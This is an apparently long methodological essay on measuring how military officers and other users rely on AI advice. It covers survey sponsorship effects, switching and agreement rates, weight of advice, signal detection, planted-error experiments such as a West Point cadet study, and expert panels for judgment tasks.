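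Researchers can also randomise the sponsor by sending everyone the same questionnaire, half with a cover letter from the office promoting the AI system and half with one from a university partner. If the first group reports more trust, the sponsor's name has affected the answers. Both organisations must be involved in the study, or the letters would be deceptive. If the department funds the research, both versions of the consent form must say so, which weakens the contrast. Soldiers in the same unit may compare letters, so it is safer to randomise whole units, but the study then needs many more units. The result shows only the difference between the two sponsors. If soldiers assume that every survey reaches their commander, both groups will overstate their trust and the difference will be close to zero.

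Researchers can also deliberately create pressure to give the expected answer, known as experimenter demand, and measure its effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) tried this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, with around 19,000 participants and 11 standard economics games. In a study of trust, researchers would tell one random group that they expect high ratings and another that they expect low ones. If the groups averaged 5.4 and 4.6, for example, the average rating without pressure should lie between those figures. Mummolo and Peterson report that de Quidt and colleagues found only modest demand effects in their games.

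The bounds hold only if the researchers apply at least as much pressure as participants already face. A sentence from a civilian academic probably cannot outweigh a general's speech. If it cannot, both averages would be too high and the true figure could be below 4.6. A general could deliver the message instead, but that would put real command pressure on soldiers in order to study it.

Researchers can check what people say against logs of what they do, as Ranes and colleagues did with Army aviators. A mismatch cannot show that anyone distorted their answers, because workload and other factors also affect use. Matching ratings with logs also requires identifying each person's records, at least by a code, which makes it harder to promise anonymity.

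Pressure can also distort usage logs. The Department of War plans to base funding on usage, which gives a staff a reason to open an AI tool and ignore its output, much as squads collected certificates for a course that one soldier had taken. A count of log-ins would then overstate reliance. A record of which recommendations people accepted, changed or rejected is harder to fake, because anyone who accepts bad advice just to appear to rely on the tool has to work with the resulting plan.

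## Behavioural measures: agreement, switching and appropriate reliance

Most measures of reliance use a record of the advice an operator accepted and rejected. Researchers can learn more from this record if the operator gave her own answer before seeing the AI's.

Suppose a participant must decide whether the vehicle in each of a series of drone images is a military target. In a *two-step* experiment, she looks at an image and answers yes or no, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. In a *one-step* experiment, she sees the image and the AI's answer together and answers once. The two-step procedure comes from research on how people use advice from other people. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance in April 2026, and 20 of them used the two-step procedure.

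### What each design loses

A one-step experiment cannot show whether an operator gave an answer because of the AI's advice or would have given it without the advice. If her answers match the AI's on 90 of 100 images, the AI may have changed her mind on 30 of them or on none. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the distinction matters ethically as well as scientifically, because an AI that leads someone into an error differs from one that fails to prevent an error they would have made anyway.

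Researchers can recover some of the missing information by having similar operators judge the same images without the AI. Comparing the two groups shows how much the AI changed operators' decisions overall, but not which of an individual operator's decisions it changed.

A two-step experiment makes the operator give an answer before seeing the AI's output, which she might never do at work. In many jobs the output is already on the screen when the person starts to think, as when a radar display labels a track "hostile". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the one-step design for this reason. They also warn that people may anchor on their first answer and be reluctant to abandon it.

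Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also change people's behaviour by making them think. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, who successfully used an initial answer as one of several ways to reduce over-reliance. If giving an initial answer reduces over-reliance, a two-step experiment could show less of it than the same operators would show with the equipment as the army fields it.

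Some evidence suggests that showing people the AI's advice before they make their own judgement has only a small effect. In an online experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The two groups were about equally accurate. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best attainable scores differed between the groups, so equal accuracy may not mean equally good use of the advice. An evaluator of a military system could run both designs on the same images and compare how often people's final answers agree with the AI's.

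### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Researchers can calculate it from either design without knowing the right answers. But it also counts matches where the person would have given the same answer without the advice.

This complicates comparisons between behaviour and stated attitudes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers about how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, and explained about 18% of the variation in agreement. The link is closer than the one Ranes and colleagues found among Army aviators. Some of it could still be coincidence, because a person who happens to reason like the AI will often agree with it and may come to think of this agreement as reliance.

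The *switching rate* is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed to the AI's answer. It excludes coincidental agreement, but it requires a two-step design to record the person's first answer. He et al. used both rates in an experiment in which 249 people answered logic questions with an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. People who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI less.

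Neither rate suits a numerical estimate, where an officer can move part of the way towards the advice. For these, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose an officer thinks a convoy will need 40 hours, the AI says 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 hours across the 20-hour gap between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula is undefined if her first estimate equals the AI's, because it then divides by zero. It also ignores direction, so an officer who reacted against the advice and moved from 40 hours to 25 would get 0.75 too. The fraction is inverted in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, so anyone copying it from there needs to swap the numerator and denominator.

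### Two officers with the same switching rate

All three measures show how much people rely on an AI, but not whether they should. Suppose two officers, A and B, each judge 200 images with a yes-or-no answer. For simplicity, assume their first answers are identical and they never change an answer the AI agrees with.

| Who was right at first | Images | A switched to the AI's answer | B switched to the AI's answer |
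|---|---|---|---|
| Both officer and AI | 116 | – | – |
| Only the AI | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| Only the officer | 24 | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 16 | – | – |

The AI is right on 160 images (80%), and each officer working unaided is right on 140 (70%). Because each image has only two possible answers, the officer and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 132 images. They disagree on the other 68.

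Each officer switches in 51 of the 68 disagreements and so ends up agreeing with the AI on 183 images. The officers therefore have the same switching rate (75%) and the same agreement rate (91.5%).

A finishes with 157 correct answers (78.5%): the 116 that both had right, 34 good switches, and 7 correct answers that he kept. He would have done better to copy the AI every time. B finishes with 175 (87.5%), which beats both the AI and her own unaided score. Schoeffer and colleagues derived a formula for the range of final accuracy possible at a given AI accuracy and agreement rate. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and an agreement rate of 91.5%, final accuracy could be anywhere from 71.5% to 88.5%.

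Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that tell such officers apart:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right. A scores 34 out of 44 (77%) and B scores 43 out of 44 (98%).
- *Relative self-reliance* is the number of correct refusals to switch divided by the number of cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong. A scores 7 out of 24 (29%) and B scores 16 out of 24 (67%).

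A high score on one ratio, such as A's 77%, means little without the other, because an officer who switched at random in 75% of disagreements would on average score 75% and 25%. A useful check is to add the two ratios. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will average a total of 100%, however often they switch. A's total is 106% and B's is 164%. Signal detection theory extends this comparison by separating a person's ability to spot errors from their general readiness to accept advice.

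Adding the two ratios together changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of the chosen reviews. Without explanations, participants scored 29.6% for relative AI reliance and 71.9% for relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the ratios total 101.5%, which means participants switched almost as often when they should not have (28% of cases) as when they should have (30%), so they were reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was right. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the ratios were 38.9% and 69.5%, a modest improvement to a total of 108%.

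The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. People apparently became more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

Trust may work in a similar way. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose 30 patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI, and rate their trust in the AI after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise.

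This is better evidence that stated trust predicts use than most questionnaire studies provide, perhaps because the doctors gave each rating just before the next decision. They also learned the correct diagnosis after every case. An operator who identifies targets in war may never find out whether she was right, so she would have less evidence on which to base her trust. The study recruited only 20 doctors for each version of the experiment.

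### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

The two ratios show that A does worse than B, but not what A should do about it. Guo and colleagues approach this by asking how well an ideal decision-maker would have done with the same information. They define reliance much as the switching rate does, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's score with three others:

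- The *baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always ignoring it. For A and B, it is the AI's 80%.
- The *benchmark* is the score of a rational decision-maker who picks the better answer in each case. If she always knew whom to believe, she would be right in every image except the 16 that both got wrong. That is 184 out of 200, or 92%.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the score of the same rational decision-maker if she had to switch exactly as often as the real officer. With 51 switches to make, she would use 44 on the images where only the AI was right and waste the other 7. She would score 177, or 88.5%.

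*Reliance loss* is the drop from 92% to 88.5% caused by switching too often or too rarely, and it is 3.5 points for both officers. *Discrimination loss* is the further drop from 88.5% to the officer's actual score, caused by accepting the wrong pieces of advice. It is 10 points for A and 1 point for B.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that a person and an AI could gain by working together. The gap here is 12 points, so A's discrimination loss is 83% of the possible gain and B's is 8%. Their reliance loss is 29%.

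Both officers over-rely on the AI by this definition, since each switches 51 times and the ideal is 44. A needs training in recognising which images the AI gets wrong. Simply switching less often would probably make him worse, because his switches are close to random and the AI is right in 65% of disagreements (44 out of 68).

The 92% benchmark is generous because it can be reached only if the officer can tell from each image who is right. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker choose only the better policy for each group. In the extreme case, where nothing about the images or the answers distinguished good advice from bad, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. The benchmark would then fall to 80%, and two officers who switched in 75% of disagreements would be under-relying. Whether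 a switching rate is too high or too low therefore depends on what the officer could have known.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

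In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether a person and an AI do better together. A military evaluator could check for this in advance by testing operators and the AI separately. If operators are almost never right when the AI is wrong, the trial will show little about how well they combine its advice with their own judgement.

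The method also lets researchers weigh errors by their consequences. Accuracy counts a strike on a civilian lorry and a missed tank as one error each, but a scoring rule can penalise the first far more heavily. Someone has to set those penalties, and their choice will affect who appears to rely appropriately on the AI.

### Three rival definitions

Researchers have not agreed which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Under the *traditional* view, used in 10 studies, a person over-relies whenever their final answer matches wrong advice, whatever their first answer was. Schemmer and colleagues' *appropriateness* view, used in another 10, covers only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The *dominance* view, used in the remaining two, covers every combination of first answer, advice and final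 answer, and is used to assess whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

The views differ most over the 16 images on which the officer and the AI made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the AI or on her own judgement. But an AI that confirms an officer's error may stop her from checking again, which could be the most dangerous case in target identification.

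Reports can give very different over-reliance rates for the same officer, depending on which denominator they use. On the traditional view, officer A's rate is 82.5%, because he accepted wrong advice in 33 of the 40 images where the AI erred. Srinivasan and Thomason count only disagreements in which the AI was wrong, and he accepted its advice in 17 of those 24, or 71%. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 17 errors by all 68 disagreements, giving 25%.

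A single combined score can mislead in a different way, because it can rise when people accept more advice of every kind from an AI that is usually right. The traditional score is a person's share of appropriate decisions, which in a yes-or-no task is the same as their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the explanations did not measurably help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as an improvement in that ability.

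None of the three views has norms for military staff. Researchers recruited mostly novices and used a simulated AI in seven of the 22 studies, and most of the tasks had a fixed right answer. A brigade that measured its officers' relative self-reliance at 60% would have no figure from a similar group to compare it with.

### Luck

All of these scores depend on how each case turned out, so they are affected by luck. If an officer switches to the AI's answer because her shift is ending, the switch counts as appropriate reliance if the AI happens to be right. Switching because the AI has an excellent record with that type of vehicle still counts as over-reliance in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

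Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this way of scoring *outcome-graded* and consider it inadequate. They imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same favourable recommendation from an AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as appropriate in the first case but not in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They propose *strategy-graded* reliance instead, which is appropriate if the person follows whichever of the two, human or AI, is expected to do better given what is known at the time. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time relies appropriately when they follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when it fails.

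The strategy-graded definition is fairer to the officer and closer to how a commander would judge her. It is also harder to apply, because researchers need to know how accurate she and the AI each are on cases of that kind. They may not have that data for a new system or an enemy that has changed its camouflage. Guo and colleagues' lower bound is a practical compromise, since it uses a standard based on what people could have learned from groups of similar cases.

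First answers can also be correct by luck. An officer who knew the answer for 40% of the images and guessed the rest would be right about 70% of the time, like A and B, and about 60 of her 140 correct answers would be guesses. If she then gave up a correct guess because the AI disagreed, her relative self-reliance would fall, although she had no good reason to stand by the guess. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer, before and after the advice. Researchers could use such ratings to calculate the ratios separately for answers the officer was sure of and answers she was unsure of.

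Luck matters less with more cases, but the ratios use only a small part of the data. Officer A's relative self-reliance is calculated from 24 of the 200 images. Someone who switched at random in 75% of disagreements would usually score between about 8% and 42% on those 24, so A's 29% is no evidence that he can spot the AI's errors. B's 67% is well above that range. In an exercise with 20 identifications, the officer would be right and the AI wrong in only two or three, too few to judge her by. More accurate systems leave even fewer such cases. An AI that is right 98% of the time makes about four errors in 200 images, and the officer will have made some of the same ones.

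## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice

An accurate AI makes too few mistakes for researchers to study how people handle them, so they often plant some. If officers catch 60% of an AI's errors, researchers would need about 92 errors to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would make that many in about 4,600 outputs. If researchers plant errors in 20% of the outputs, they need only 460 outputs.

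Planting errors also lets researchers separate the effect of faulty advice from the difficulty of the case. An AI's natural errors often come in difficult cases, which people may get wrong without any help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw an AI's wrong diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who did not see it. The AI therefore probably caused only a minority of the matches in the first group, and the difference between the groups could be chance (p = .09). With planted errors, researchers can randomly give some people sound advice and others faulty advice on the same case.

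### From cockpits to combat identification

The method owes much to aviation psychology. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues planted false instructions and alarms in flight simulations, including Skitka's experiment with students in a simple simulated aircraft. In another experiment, airline pilots shut down an engine after seeing a false fire message, although their other instruments looked normal. The researchers distinguished *commission errors*, in which people act on wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. In a passage that *Black Box Warning* quotes, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into finding other information.

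Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues applied the approach to combat identification. The participants, who were students rather than soldiers, looked at photographs of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an aid that sometimes erred. After seeing its errors, they tended to distrust even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

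### Choosing the errors

How many errors people catch depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans online to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and the extracted figure, and participants said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers by hand (a *Wizard of Oz* design), copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make on this task.

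In Beck and colleagues' study, participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. In a military plan, a wrong digit in a grid reference would resemble the first kind of error, and a misapplied rule about protected sites would resemble the last. An evaluator could therefore make the same staff look careful or careless by choosing which kind to plant. Each percentage comes from very few tables, however, so differences between the tables may explain some of the gap.

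*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of an AI's explanation affected how far physicians followed its wrong diagnoses.

The errors should also be serious. An officer who lets a misspelt village name pass may have noticed it and decided it was harmless, which is not over-reliance. But a glaring error can change how people treat later advice. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated the AI about 95 on average when it detected everyone. The rating fell to around 70 when it missed people who were barely visible, and to 56 when it missed people who were easy to see. If a researcher plants a glaring error early on, the rest of the experiment may measure the distrust it caused.

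Many researchers let participants see good advice first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right about the first 10, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

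Beck and colleagues tested the effect of early errors by making the first three answers all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no clear difference to how people handled the other seven. Ten screens may be too few for people to form a lasting impression, and people who overlook the early errors have no reason to lose confidence over them.

To measure automation bias and not just mistakes, researchers have to give participants access to evidence that contradicts the advice and enough time to use it.

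### Deceiving participants and debriefing them

These experiments usually require some deception. If the consent form says that researchers have planted ten errors, participants will look for them. One compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the AI can make mistakes, which is true, and to reveal the planted errors in a debriefing.

The debriefing is especially important if the experiment uses the name or screen layout of a real military system. Without it, officers could return to their units distrusting their equipment because of errors it never made, or remembering a false rule for recognising an enemy vehicle. But participants talk to each other, so debriefing one company on Monday may alert the company that arrives on Tuesday. Researchers can delay the debriefing until everyone has finished, provided nobody will use the false information in the meantime. Before revealing the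 deception, they can ask participants whether they suspected it, and check whether those who did caught more errors.

### Nine countries and one military academy

Horowitz and Kahn planted errors in a simple military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

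Most rounds followed the two-step procedure. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They randomised whether the recommendation was right, so about half the advice was wrong. One of the nine conditions offered no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to switch when the advice came from an AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the rate rises from 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25%, then falls to 16% for people with the most. They attribute this to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

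Like any switching rate, the curve describes willingness to take advice and does not measure automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and it is sensible for someone who is guessing to listen to an adviser who may know more.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. This time they counted automation-bias errors, in which a participant switched from their first answer to the AI's wrong advice. The count covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

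The cadets made automation-bias errors in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These rates look low partly because they apparently include rounds in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. The paper's total of 516 rounds is close to the 524 or so expected if every round with AI advice were counted, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

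They also report that "algorithm aversion", which they define as rejecting correct advice, was about equally common among cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). These percentages seem implausibly high. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so both groups would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

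### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education and exposure to AI. West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove this explanation. Defense One's 2026 headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, is stronger than the evidence supports.

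Age is unlikely to explain the gap, since the cadets averaged 22.8 years and the public 22.1. Other differences are harder to dismiss:

- Nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The academy selects its students, and those who apply may already differ from other young people.
- The cadets attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries.
- The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI tools had become much more familiar.
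- Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public.
- The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public.

The gap in skill between the cadets and the public is the most troublesome. The task had only two possible answers, so wrong advice could contradict only participants who had started with the right one. If practice scores carried over to the main task, wrong advice contradicted about 77% of the cadets' initial answers and 52% of the public's. On that assumption, cadets gave up a contradicted correct answer about 11% of the time and the public about 35%, a wider gap than the published one. But many of the public's correct answers must have been guesses, which they had little reason to defend. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they could recognise the aircraft, regardless of what they had learned about AI.

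Kahn and colleagues adjusted their statistical model for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, and the cadets' odds of an error were still about 60% lower. However, five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill, and the model does not adjust for nationality or the year of the survey. AI background also did not predict errors in the model, which weakens the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

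The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), while the public switched at about the same rate under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as good calibration. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible outside the laboratory, but in this experiment the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

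A better test would give the AI training to a random half of a cadet class before the task and to the other half afterwards. Even if the training clearly helped cadets, it might not help the rest of the force. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that gives a reason for caution about training. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given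 to the other half. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both averages include the three cases for which everyone had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The drop may have been larger for doctors who read the faulty advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only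 about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, and the doctors who received planted errors also missed the good advice that the other group had. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the loss of ChatGPT's help rather than the harm done by its errors. Because every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, but it does show that doctors who have taken such a course can still be misled.

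### Separating skill from suspicion

An officer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything the AI produces. Researchers can use *signal detection theory* to distinguish this from real skill. The theory assumes that each output gives the officer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Faulty outputs tend to seem more likely to be wrong than sound ones, but some sound outputs seem more suspect than some faulty ones. The officer flags an output when its apparent likelihood of being wrong passes a personal threshold.

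*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well she can tell faulty outputs from sound ones:

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of 0 means she cannot tell the two apart. *Bias*, written c, describes her threshold for flagging an output and is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means she flags them readily.

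Suppose that two officers, C and D, each review 50 outputs, 10 of which contain planted errors.

| | Officer C | Officer D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Outputs judged correctly | 84% | 66% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | +0.51 | −0.51 |

C and D are equally good at telling sound outputs from faulty ones, and differ only in that D is more suspicious. She catches three more errors than C but raises 12 more false alarms, so C is right more often. D's approach is better if missing an error does more than four times as much harm as flagging a sound output. That threshold depends on how common errors are. If only one output in 50 were wrong, missing an error would have to do 49 times as much harm.

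Ten errors are too few to estimate either officer's performance precisely. The 95% confidence interval for C's catch rate runs from roughly 31% to 83%, and D's from about 60% to 98%. C's true d′ could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.5. Researchers can learn more by combining results from many officers. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study of 34 participants, mostly nurses, who together accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1, with a bias towards accepting.

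Signal detection also helps to interpret results from Beck and colleagues. Half of their participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. This group flagged fewer errors but also fewer correct figures, and their accuracy barely changed. The extra work seems to have made them more reluctant to flag anything, without making them worse at telling errors from correct figures. A military system that requires a written reason for each rejection, as Richard and colleagues recommend, could likewise make users more reluctant to reject recommendations, unless accepting one takes as much effort.

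The other result is that participants' attitudes to AI and automation predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a questionnaire about these attitudes, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This is better evidence that attitudes predict behaviour than the study of 17 Army aviators could provide. But the sceptics also flagged more correct figures as wrong, and the task favoured suspicion because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. With an AI that was usually right, the same sceptics might have been less accurate than everyone else.

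### Are planted errors too common and too easy?

The AI's advice was wrong half the time in the West Point experiment and, for doctors in the faulty-advice group, in the Pakistani trial. No army would knowingly field an AI with that error rate, and real systems can be much more accurate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined the records of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. Physicians who reviewed the records found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them.

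The frequency of planted errors matters because people miss more of what they rarely see. Researchers have found this *prevalence effect* in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. In a second experiment, on a commercial platform, 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. Practice-style images with feedback were mixed into the work, and people missed fewer of the cancerous cells they had to label when half of these practice-style images showed cancerous cells.

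Planted errors could plausibly have the same effect, although nobody in those experiments was checking an AI's advice. Officers who see an error in every second output will learn to look for errors, and will probably catch more than they would in ordinary work. They may also be more alert because they know researchers are watching. If so, planted-error experiments underestimate over-reliance.

Evidence from real errors does not settle whether this happens. In the Kenyan clinics, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) ended up in the final notes. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Skitka's students, whose aid was wrong only 6% of the time, followed about 65% of its planted errors. The tasks and people differ too much for these figures to show much about the effect of error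 frequency. Planted errors could also be harder to spot than real ones if researchers make them subtle.

A direct test would randomly assign officers to see errors in either 2% or 20% of otherwise identical outputs. With 92 officers in the 2% group, each would need to review only 50 outputs, including one planted error, for researchers to estimate the group's catch rate about as precisely as in the example that opened this section. They would learn almost nothing about any one officer, however. Researchers should use mistakes the system has really made and vary where the error appears, so that fatigue and early caution do not distort the result. The test could show how much vigilance comes from planting so many errors, but not how the officers would behave in danger.

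## Judging reliance when experts disagree about the right answer

Researchers who plant an error in an AI's advice know that the advice is wrong, but most choices in a military plan have no known right answer. Suppose an AI recommends that a supply convoy take the northern of two routes. If the officer accepts, nobody learns how the southern route would have gone. If the convoy arrives, the reason may be good advice or luck. A second officer who agrees with the first on every fact may still prefer the southern route because, although it is slower, it keeps the fighting away from a village.

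DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), an announcement from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, calls decisions "difficult" when trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. Fok and Weld cite an older distinction from research on groups between *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and *judgmental* tasks, which do not. Recognising an aircraft is intellective. Choosing a course of action involves both kinds of task, because planners must calculate whether the lorries carry enough fuel and judge whether the risk to the village is worth taking. Evaluators can score the calculation in the usual way, but they need another standard for the judgment.

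### Why outcomes mislead

Suppose the northern route gives a convoy an 80% chance of arriving and the southern route 60%, and the two are otherwise equal. An officer who always follows the AI's recommendation to go north makes the better choice each time, but one convoy in five fails to arrive, and a researcher who scores by outcome will label those acceptances over-reliance. If another officer always overrules the AI and goes south, 60% of her convoys arrive, so most of her rejections look justified even though each was the worse choice.

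More data helps only slowly. If one convoy takes each route, the northern one does better in only 32% of pairs, the southern one does better in 12%, and the outcomes are the same in 56%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 80 convoys on each route. No brigade sends 160 convoys under unchanged conditions, and the enemy would notice the pattern long before the researcher had enough data.

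Guo and colleagues point out that scoring each decision as right or wrong also ignores the size of a mistake. Rejecting the 80% route for the 60% one loses 20 more convoys in every hundred, but few commanders would call it under-reliance to reject it for a 78% route, which loses only two more.

### Expert panels

Researchers can ask experts whether the advice was sound instead of waiting for outcomes. In a careful study, each expert judges the cases alone, without knowing what the AI recommended, what the officer decided or what happened next. The researchers report how closely the experts agreed before any discussion.

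The choice of experts can greatly change the result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with help from an AI. The AI was right on 35 of the 50, according to the labels in a public image library. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing the labels or the answers from the AI and the students. They put 23 images in an indeterminate grade between healthy and arthritic. Their agreement before discussion was poor, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

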